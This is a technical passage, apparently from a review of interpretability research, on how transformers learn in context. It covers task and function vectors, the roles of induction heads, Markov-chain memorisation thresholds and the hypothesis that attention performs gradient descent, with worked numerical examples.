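Two groups showed in 2023 that a single vector can stand in for the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They extracted and inserted the vector as follows:

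1. Replace Corn with an unrelated word, such as Plum, so that the vector can't contain anything about corn.
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$, somewhere in the middle of the network.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's residual stream after layer $L$ with the saved vector.

On 18 simple tasks, a prompt with the task vector but no examples kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the examples gave. Without the vector, the same prompt reached only 10 to 20 percent. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the early layers compress the examples into a task vector and the later layers apply it to the new input.

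They also gave LLaMA examples of one task, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, while inserting the vector for a different task, such as capitalising the letter. The model did the vector's task 77 percent of the time. For two verb tasks, forming the past tense and the "-ing" form, the figure was 95 percent.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs,

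$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t},$$

and they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network.

Over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation, adding the vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of the word in 55 percent of cases with the antonym vector, up from 1.5 percent. Averaging the whole residual stream instead of the selected heads gave only 9.5 percent accuracy on the six tasks.

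### A program or a pointer to one

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference, which in programming is a value that points to a procedure stored elsewhere. On their account, the vector triggers a procedure but doesn't perform it. This fits the finding that adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, because the layers that would carry out the task have already run.

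Factual tasks allow a simpler argument. Suppose a prompt gives the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya, and the vector taken from it makes the model answer "Lima" for Peru. None of the examples mentions Lima, so that fact must come from the weights, and the vector can at most specify "capital of".

In other tasks the vector could be a program. If the examples come from the rule $2x + 3$, a vector that encodes 2 and 3 specifies the answer for every input, and the weights only have to multiply and add. But the tasks in both studies were mostly ones that pretraining would have taught, such as translation and verb forms, so the results can't show what a vector contains when the weights lack the rule. Todd and colleagues found, however, that sums of function vectors sometimes trigger a combined task, which would be surprising if each vector were an arbitrary index.

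Reading the vector directly gives mixed results. Hendel and colleagues used a kind of projection known as the logit lens to convert task vectors into scores for vocabulary entries. Words like "capital" and "English" ranked near the top for the matching tasks, although they appeared nowhere in the prompts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) finds that function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens fails to decode them. How the model builds the vector is also unsettled, though *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples.

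### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Olsson and colleagues attributed most in-context learning to induction heads, whereas function vectors come from heads chosen in a different way. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked every head by its induction score and by its function-vector score, Todd and colleagues' measure of how far the head restores the right answer. The top 2 percent on each list had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. The scores are still related, because a top function-vector head typically has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

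This correlation can make the results of an ablation study misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

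Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models above 345 million weights, however, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different quantities.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt avoided the most obvious circularity by scoring and testing heads on separate tasks, but heads selected for helping with some few-shot tasks are likely to help with others.

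In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had first behaved as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model develop the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads. This explanation fits less well with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance.

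In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in three designs based on a 36-layer model with three billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer, one started with four layers and grew during training by copying blocks of layers, and one ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, while the improvement from early to late tokens depended more on induction heads. The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads of the original four-layer network.

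Improvement over a text and accuracy late in the text are different measures. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9 percent of the heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, so comparing early and late positions captures less of it. The harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, it eventually exceeded the harm from losing function-vector heads, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens.

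Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for recognition and learning in separate heads. A head scored high for recognition if its output lay largely in the directions that raise or lower the labels' logits. It scored high for learning if, within those directions, its output favoured the right label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, the top tenth of induction heads ranked on average around the top fifth for recognition but only around the middle for learning. This suggests that induction heads mostly narrow the answer down to the set of labels. This is a weaker sense of recognition than Pan and colleagues use, because a head that raises the logits of both *foo* and *bar* counts as recognising the task even though the model learned no such task in training.

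### A circuit for abstract patterns

The ABA and ABB patterns use arbitrary words, so remembered facts can't help. Given "dog sky dog", "pen cup pen" and "fox jar", a model should answer "fox". Llama 3 70B gets 95 percent of such problems right from two examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the computation through three sets of heads:

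- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "dog" they attend to the first one and write down its position in the example, which marks the word as an A whatever the word is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, read these marks at the end of the prompt and predict that the next item is also an A.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the A of the unfinished example and copy it, giving "fox".

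To separate roles from words, the researchers patched activations between prompts in which the same word played different roles. Ablating the top heads of any one set quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. In the control runs, they had to remove almost every head to get the same effect, but this comparison is lenient because they had chosen the control heads for having the least influence. The marks are also not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still carry some information about the particular words.

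Across heads, the symbolic induction score correlates at 0.82 with the function-vector score but at only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score. A function vector therefore seems to hold the predicted role, A or B, on this task.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tracked how the circuit changes as examples are added to the prompt. Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 17 percent of the time after one example, 93 percent after four and 99 percent after ten. The circuit used largely the same heads from the first example on, but the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Patching the circuit's activations from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent.

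Adding a function vector, multiplied by 25, to a prompt without examples made the model follow the ABA rule 86 percent of the time. Disabling the retrieval heads reduced this to 13 percent, while disabling the symbolic induction heads reduced it only to 65 percent. The vector largely replaces the output of the symbolic induction heads but has little effect without the later retrieval heads, which do the copying. This is what we would expect if the vector is a pointer. The task can't test for much more than that, because it has only two rules and a single yes-or-no signal is enough to choose between them.

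The mechanism also appears outside large pretrained models. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), transformers trained from scratch on abstract sequences developed a two-stage version of it, and this did not depend on built-in features of the architecture.

### Training on a known number of tasks

Nobody can be sure which tasks a pretrained language model's training text contained. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, removed this uncertainty by training two-layer transformers on $K$ tasks. Each task was a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. A ten-state chain is defined by 100 transition probabilities, which the researchers drew at random and then kept fixed. The network saw a sequence from one of the $K$ chains and had to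 predict each next state.

The network's predictions came close to one of four algorithms, depending on $K$ and how long it had trained. "Gen" stands for generalising and "Mem" for memorising, and the number shows whether the algorithm uses single states or neighbouring pairs.

| Algorithm | Prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state has occurred so far | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
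| 2-Gen | How often each state has followed the current one | An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next |
| 1-Mem | Uses state frequencies to identify the chain, then looks up its stored table | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the two MLPs combine the average with the current state |
| 2-Mem | Uses neighbouring pairs to identify the chain, then looks up its stored table | An encoder, a pooling step and a decoder |

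Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. After small corrections, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

The 2-Mem circuit produces a task vector. The first attention layer and MLP encode each neighbouring pair as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to give the prediction:

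$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(\varphi, s_n).$$

Patching $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence from another made the network predict according to the first chain's table.

### Where the algorithms agree and where they part

For example, two training chains might move between the same two states, A and B. The "sticky" chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the "jumpy" chain with probability 0.1. Both visit A and B equally often, so 1-Mem can't distinguish them. Doing so requires looking at pairs of consecutive states.

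After a sequence ending in A, 2-Gen gives another A probability $(m+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier steps from A and $m$ is how many of those led to A again. 2-Mem computes how likely each training chain is. Each stay multiplies the odds of the sticky chain over the jumpy one by nine, and each switch divides them by nine.

| Sequence | True probability of A | 2-Mem | 2-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
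| Sticky chain, A A A A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Sticky chain, 100 steps, 90 of them stays | 0.90 | 0.90 | 46/52 ≈ 0.88 |
| New chain that stays with probability 0.6, 100 steps, 60 of them stays | 0.60 | 0.90 | 31/52 ≈ 0.60 |

(In the longer sequences, half of the steps start from A, with the same share of stays.) On the sticky chain, the two algorithms nearly agree after 100 steps, and 2-Mem is better after three steps because it has only two candidates. On the new chain, 2-Mem calculates that the sticky chain is $9^{60-40} = 9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, times more likely than the jumpy one, and confidently gives the wrong probability. It would be hard to tell which algorithm the network used by testing it only on long sequences from its training chains.

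A network that runs 2-Mem stores all $K$ tables in its weights, so someone who could decode them could list every task the network can do. The weights of a network that runs 2-Gen contain a rule for counting and no tables.

### Two thresholds in the number of tasks

Every network starts with 1-Gen, and what it does next depends on $K$. Below about 94 chains, the network moves to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, and never handles new chains well. Above that threshold, it switches abruptly to 2-Gen. If $K$ is still below a second threshold, which Gibson and colleagues put at about 7,000, the network eventually memorises the training chains and loses its ability to generalise. Above the second threshold, it should keep 2-Gen indefinitely.

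The lower threshold arises because the memorising and induction circuits compete during training. Whichever predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and so a stronger training signal, which holds the other back. Memorising takes longer as the number of chains, $K$, grows, but the induction circuit forms after about the same number of steps regardless of $K$. Near 94 chains, the random starting weights determined whether a network formed the induction circuit early or never formed it. Slowing the induction circuit's learning, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the current chain sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold.

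The induction circuit appears abruptly for much the same reason that Muşat and colleagues found with item–label pairs. In a simplified network with eight adjustable quantities besides its position settings, only two drive the change: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer matches states. Each is of little use without the other, but small statistical biases in the sequences slowly increase both. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. The predicted time before the circuit appears grows roughly as $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$. Experiments with simple training methods confirmed this, but the prediction doesn't hold for more sophisticated methods.

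The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolating how long 2-Gen lasts as $K$ grows. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains the network memorises gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the 2-Mem circuit, removing one layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The network therefore has more difficulty getting from the task vector to the right table than telling the chains apart.

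Kapl and colleagues saw a similar loss of generality in an image-labelling task that their networks could solve either from examples or by memorising fixed labels. Accuracy on new classes rose early in training, then fell as the networks got better at memorising. The grown and looped networks kept more of their accuracy on new classes than an ordinary network of the same depth.

Task vectors can also represent tasks the network has not memorised. Gibson and colleagues trained the stripped-down circuit on very many chains and gave $\varphi$ at least 100 numbers, enough for a whole transition table. The circuit then came close to 2-Gen without any induction head. In the full network that had memorised its chains, $\varphi$ instead encoded how likely each training chain was, so it acted as a pointer to those chains.

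The two-state example shows that the vector alone may not reveal whether it is a pointer or a program, because that depends on the decoder's weights. Let $\lambda$ be +1 for a stay and −1 for a switch, so that $\varphi$ is 0.8 for the sticky sequence of 100 steps and 0.2 for the new one. A decoder that looks up the sticky chain whenever $\varphi$ is positive gives a stay probability of 0.90 for both sequences. A decoder that computes $(1+\varphi)/2$ gives 0.90 and 0.60, which are both correct.

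## In-context gradient descent

In 2022, several research groups proposed that networks infer new rules from examples by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train them. On this account, the attention layers fit a small model to the examples in the prompt and keep it in the activations. If that's right, knowing the method would be enough to work out the inferred program on paper, as in the earlier straight-line example.

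### From a gradient step to an attention head

Suppose a prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $x_i$ is a vector and each $y_i$ a number, followed by a query $x_q$ whose number is missing. The simplest model to fit is a linear one, which predicts $w \cdot x$. Its squared error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and the gradient of this error is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. A step of gradient descent moves $w$ against the gradient by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step gives

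$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{prediction} = w \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention head, which has no softmax, computes $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$, which has the same form. If the key and query matrices select the $x$ part of each token, and the value matrix selects $y$ and multiplies it by $\eta$, the head's output is exactly the prediction after one gradient step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives this construction, with $\eta/N$ in place of $\eta$ because its loss averages the error over $N$ examples. No mainstream language model of the time used linear attention.

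Regrouping the sum shows what the context has contributed:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q.$$

The matrix in brackets depends on the examples but not on the query. It works like a weight matrix, except that it is computed anew from each prompt. Computing it before the query arrives is partial evaluation, and it yields a real simplification because the matrix stays the same size however many examples there are. Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way because it exponentiates each $k_i \cdot q$ before summing, so an ordinary head has to keep all the keys and values until the query arrives.

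A second layer can take a second step of gradient descent. The network can subtract the prediction $w \cdot x_i$ from each label $y_i$, and the next layer fits the remainder in the same way, so the network doesn't need to store $w$. The residual stream suits this method because every layer adds its result to what is already there.

### Data that separate the algorithms

Several other methods also fit a line to examples. Least squares finds the $w$ with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the squared error $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, which keeps $w$ small, and its solution is

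$$w = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With the examples $x_1 = (1,0)$, $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (1,1)$, $y_2 = 1$, one gradient step with $\eta = 0.5$ gives $w = 0.5 \times [2(1,0) + 1(1,1)] = (1.5, 0.5)$ and predicts 2.0 for the query $(1,1)$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = (1, 0)$ and predicts 1.0. If the second example is instead $x_2 = (0,1)$ with $y_2 = -1$, both methods give $w = (1, -0.5)$, so they agree on every query and predict 0.5 for $(1,1)$.

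| Second example | Query | One gradient step | Two gradient steps | Ridge regression | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), label 1 | (1,1) | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1,1), label 1 | (1,0) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| (0,1), label −1 | (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first pair of inputs overlap because both point partly along the first axis. A single gradient step counts their labels twice in that direction, while ridge regression corrects for the overlap by inverting a matrix. The second pair are perpendicular and need no correction, so one step matches ridge regression whenever $\eta = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Random vectors in many dimensions tend to be close to perpendicular, so prompts with only a few random examples are poor tests for distinguishing the two methods.

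The query in the first row is identical to $x_2$, so a network that merely copied the label of the matching example would also answer 1.0. The second row distinguishes all four methods, but only for this number of steps. With more steps, gradient descent on these data converges to least squares, and eventually the two methods' outputs are too close to tell apart.

### What the first experiments compared

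In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch, only on problems of this kind. Each prompt used a new random $w$ and random 20-dimensional inputs. Least squares recovers $w$ exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

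The network can't have achieved this by remembering its training problems. It saw about 32 million different $w$ during training, and predicting with the best of those would still leave an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different $w$, and its error was similar to the original network's.

They compared the transformer's outputs with those of several baselines, and the results count against the simplest version of the gradient descent account, in which the transformer takes a single step. One baseline estimates $w$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples, which is the formula for one gradient step from zero. It did far worse than the transformer, so the transformer's 12 layers must compute more than that one step.

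In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) combined constructions with a more careful comparison of outputs. They proved that a transformer can take a gradient step on one example with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to the input dimension $d$. A similar design updates a ridge regression solution to include one more example, but it needs a width proportional to $d^2$ because it must store a matrix.

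Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on eight-dimensional problems and compared the predictions, and the $w$ they implied, with those of each textbook method. By both measures, their 16-layer model closely matched least squares on data without noise. It matched ridge regression much less closely, as it did gradient descent with either one step or one pass through the examples one at a time. The best match changed with the depth of the network and the amount of noise. Large networks approached the Bayesian prediction, which averages over every possible $w$, weighted by its probability given the examples. Probes on the late layers could decode $w$, but only if the probes were nonlinear, and Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

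Only von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with weights set by hand to perform gradient descent. They trained a single layer of linear attention on ten-dimensional linear regression problems with ten examples each, and gave the hand-built layer the learning rate that minimized its error. The two layers made nearly identical predictions, including on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. After a correction for scale, the two sets of weight matrices looked alike, and a layer built from their average performed just as well. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions alone, because the weights determine what the layer computes on every prompt of that form.

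A single layer of linear attention can use the examples only through sums such as $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and it cannot invert the second, so it has few useful options apart from a gradient step. This makes it less surprising that training such a layer produces gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that one step is the best a single layer of linear attention can do in its setting. Finding that solution in a trained layer shows that training worked, but not that transformers with more options would learn gradient descent.

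*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to several layers. It constructs a multi-layer linear transformer and analyses what training converges to, according to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026). Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs usually vary ten times as much along one axis as along another, a fixed matrix in the weights can compensate. Ridge regression, in the worked example, also compensates for an overlap that occurs only in the current prompt, which a fixed matrix can't do.

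### Deeper networks and faster methods

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear attention networks with multiple layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. To explain the difference, they introduced a variant of gradient descent called GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step and also multiplies every input by $I - \gamma \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which shrinks inputs along directions that the examples cover heavily. With $\gamma$ tuned, GD++ matched a two-layer network with shared weights almost perfectly.

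Matching GD++ to a five-layer network required a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer. A rule with ten adjustable numbers can fit many things, so the match is weaker evidence than it was for a single layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the error, at least with the simple scale correction. The evidence that deep networks implement GD++ therefore comes mostly from their behavior.

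Fu, Chen, Jia and Sharan put a rival account in the title of a 2024 paper, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Newton's method for inverting a matrix is an example. Writing $S$ for $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, it starts from $M_0 = \eta I$ and repeats

$$M_{k+1} = M_k\,(2I - S M_k),$$

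with $w = M_k \sum_i y_i x_i$ at every stage. At $k = 0$ this is one gradient step. After $k$ rounds it gives exactly the $w$ that gradient descent reaches after $2^k$ steps. In the worked example, one round gives $M_1$ with rows (0.5, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), so $w = (1.25, 0)$, the same as two gradient steps.

One way to tell the two accounts apart is to measure how quickly the error falls from layer to layer. On the overlapping examples with $\eta = 0.5$, twelve plain gradient steps leave about 8 percent of the original error in the slowest direction, while five rounds of Newton's method leave about 0.1 percent. The comparison is inexact because one round may take more than one layer. Still, a network of modest depth that matches least squares on strongly overlapping inputs is unlikely to be taking plain gradient steps. GD++ falls between the two because it also corrects for curvature,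 so part of the disagreement is about what to call the algorithm.

### Softmax attention, labels and sequences

Linear attention and linear regression are both far from what language models do, so von Oswald and colleagues also tried more realistic setups. Adding an MLP before the attention layer let the network fit a linear model to transformed inputs, which is enough to fit curves such as sine waves. When they put each $x$ and its $y$ in separate tokens, the first layer had to copy each pair into one token, much as a previous-token head does, before the second layer could take a gradient step. They couldn't train this network without a softmax in the first layer. When they used softmax attention for the regression itself, the trained networks still performed well but matched gradient descent less closely.

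Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found a description that fits softmax attention better. Their task is classification, with each label $y_i$ written as a vector that has a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. If all inputs have length 1, a single softmax layer can produce the class scores

$$c \sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}.$$

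Dragutinović and colleagues proved that this formula is one step of kernel gradient descent from zero. The kernel replaces the dot product $x_i \cdot x_q$ with a measure of similarity that falls with distance at a rate set by $\sigma$. The denominator acts as a learning rate that adapts to the context, with smaller steps when many examples are close to the query. They then trained one-layer softmax models on a synthetic task with five classes and 100 examples. The trained models' predictions were almost the same as the formula's. Some runs learned the reverse strategy, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels.

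The formula can be read more simply as a vote in which each example supports its own label and examples similar to the query count for more. The few-shot lookup circuit that Gao and Gao traced in Qwen works on that principle, although they found no step that fits a rule. So a single step of gradient descent from zero can be the same computation as looking up similar examples. The two differ only from the second step, when gradient descent must correct the errors left by the first and a lookup makes no such correction.

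Zhang and Cao study such repeated steps with softmax attention, in a proof about simplified models. They consider examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and write $z_i = y_i x_i$. The aim is a vector $\theta$ for which every $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive, since this means that $\theta$ classifies every example correctly. A suitable head gives example $i$ a score of $-\theta \cdot z_i$ and computes

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}\, z_i}{\sum_j e^{-\theta \cdot z_j}}.$$

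The numerator is the downhill direction of the error $\sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}$, and the softmax does the division, so this is a normalised gradient step. The examples that $\theta$ gets most wrong receive the most attention. Zhang and Cao proved that $L$ layers can take exactly $L$ such steps, and that with more layers $\theta$ approaches the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

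They also proved that training can find the right layer in an unusual setup. The network has an input slot reserved for $\theta$, has no MLPs, and is trained to predict the result of a gradient step rather than the correct label. They then apply the trained layer repeatedly. Because the training targets already demonstrate gradient descent, the proof doesn't establish what the network would learn from ordinary data.

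The closest of these results to language modelling is in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026). D'Angelo and Flammarion generated each token in a sequence from one of the previous $m$ tokens, chosen at random. Every sequence used the same table of transition probabilities, so a network could store the table in its weights. The network had to infer from the context how often each earlier position served as the source, because this differed between sequences.

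These source probabilities must be positive and add up to one, and an ordinary gradient step could break both conditions. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying each probability by an exponential factor and rescaling the total to one. For two positions, start at one half each. Suppose that over the sequence, the stored table attributes 70 percent of the tokens to the previous position and 30 percent to the one before. With a learning rate of 2, one step gives the previous position

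$$\frac{e^{2 \times 0.7}}{e^{2 \times 0.7} + e^{2 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.69.$$

D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that a three-layer attention-only transformer can do this exactly. The first layer identifies which earlier position best explains each token, the second averages these attributions, and the third uses the averages as attention scores. In small three-layer networks that they trained, the attention patterns resembled those of the construction, and in the simplified architecture the first layer's matrix closely matched the true transition table. A five-layer network performed about as well as two steps of the algorithm, but they compared only performance and don't claim that the network runs the algorithm.

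### Do pretrained language models do this?

Language models are not trained on sets of regression problems like the ones in these experiments, so the results don't show that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Many few-shot prompts would also be poorly suited to gradient descent, since fitting a model to a few countries and their capitals can't supply the capital of another country.

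*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, a 2023 paper, claims that language models secretly perform gradient descent. It drops the softmax from attention and splits the output into a part that would be there without the examples and a part that the examples add, $\big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\big)\,q$, which it calls a gradient update. The algebra is right, but it holds for any linear attention head, including one with random weights. A true gradient is made of errors multiplied by inputs, so showing that a head performs gradient descent would require showing that its values encode some model's errors on the examples.

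As further evidence, the paper reports that in real GPT models, the changes caused by examples in the prompt resemble those caused by fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on the same examples more than they resemble random changes. But prompt examples and fine-tuning both make the model better at the task, and random changes generally don't, so some resemblance is likely whatever the mechanism.

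Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against the gradient-descent account. They distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on its context. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on any well-defined task. The constructions support the first hypothesis, but Shen and colleagues argue that they offer little support for the second.

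Two of their objections are weaker. They point out that von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 percent zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. However, only the products of the matrices affect what a head computes, and the same computation can use dense matrices if the model stores $x$ and $y$ along directions that aren't aligned with the coordinate axes of the residual stream. They also note that GPT-J's weights keep changing during training while its few-shot ability hardly changes. This is weak evidence too, because many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm.

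Shen and colleagues have a better argument based on the order of the examples. An ordinary gradient step sums over the examples, so it can't depend on their order. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than when copies of the model were fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders, even with order-sensitive training methods. This is strong evidence against a plain sum over all the examples. It doesn't rule out every multi-step version of gradient descent, because each example in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, which would make the corrections in deeper layers depend on order.

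They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text classification datasets. They either put one to eight examples in LLaMA's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and prompted it without any. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped much less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was also usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42 percent accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69 percent.

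These results make it very unlikely that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. The founding papers proposed the narrower idea of gradient descent on a small model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or one late layer, and again found a clear gap. But they chose those matrices as plausible guesses, and acknowledge they couldn't search all possible sub-models. A small model that exists only in activations might not correspond to any block of weights one could fine-tune.

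### Extracting an algorithm from pretrained models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for the algorithm inside pretrained models using a task where the candidate algorithms make different predictions. The task was to predict the next symbol in a sequence generated by a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state emits a visible symbol with some randomness. Predicting well requires estimating the hidden state from a noisy history. Given a long enough sequence, the predictions of pretrained language models in most settings approach those of an ideal predictor that knows all the true probabilities.

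Dai and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 75 such processes and compared their predictions with those of several known methods. No method matched the models in every case. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch, the classic procedure for estimating the hidden probabilities explicitly, because it does much better than the models on short sequences. Of the three remaining families of methods, two predict the next symbol from the last $n$ symbols, using a matrix $W_t$ fitted to the sequence so far. The third, the spectral family, combines counts of single symbols, pairs and triples.

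Next they examined Qwen3-1.7B. For each method, they calculated the quantity it would track at every position, such as its current estimate of the hidden state, and trained linear probes to decode that quantity from the residual stream. They then patched the activations to change the decoded quantity to its value for a different sequence, and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly.

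Patching was essential because the probes alone would have been misleading. The simplest statistic, how often each symbol follows the current one, was easy to decode in every case, but changing it had almost no effect on the prediction in a process where the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy. Changing the prediction of the $n$-symbol methods had a clearly stronger effect. In the same process, the model's outputs came to match the linear $n$-symbol method by the 64th position, while the other two methods compared still lagged at position 4,096. When each symbol almost reveals the state, all of these methods worked about equally well, as expected of methods that nearly agree.

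Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their results are the best evidence so far that a pretrained model does something like fitting a small predictor to its context. The patching supports the finite window well, but it gives much less support for gradient descent. Their $n$-symbol family includes versions that fit $W_t$ by gradient descent and one that uses ridge regression. They patched the resulting prediction, which any of these versions could produce. Likewise, two algorithms give the same answer in the worked example when its inputs are perpendicular.

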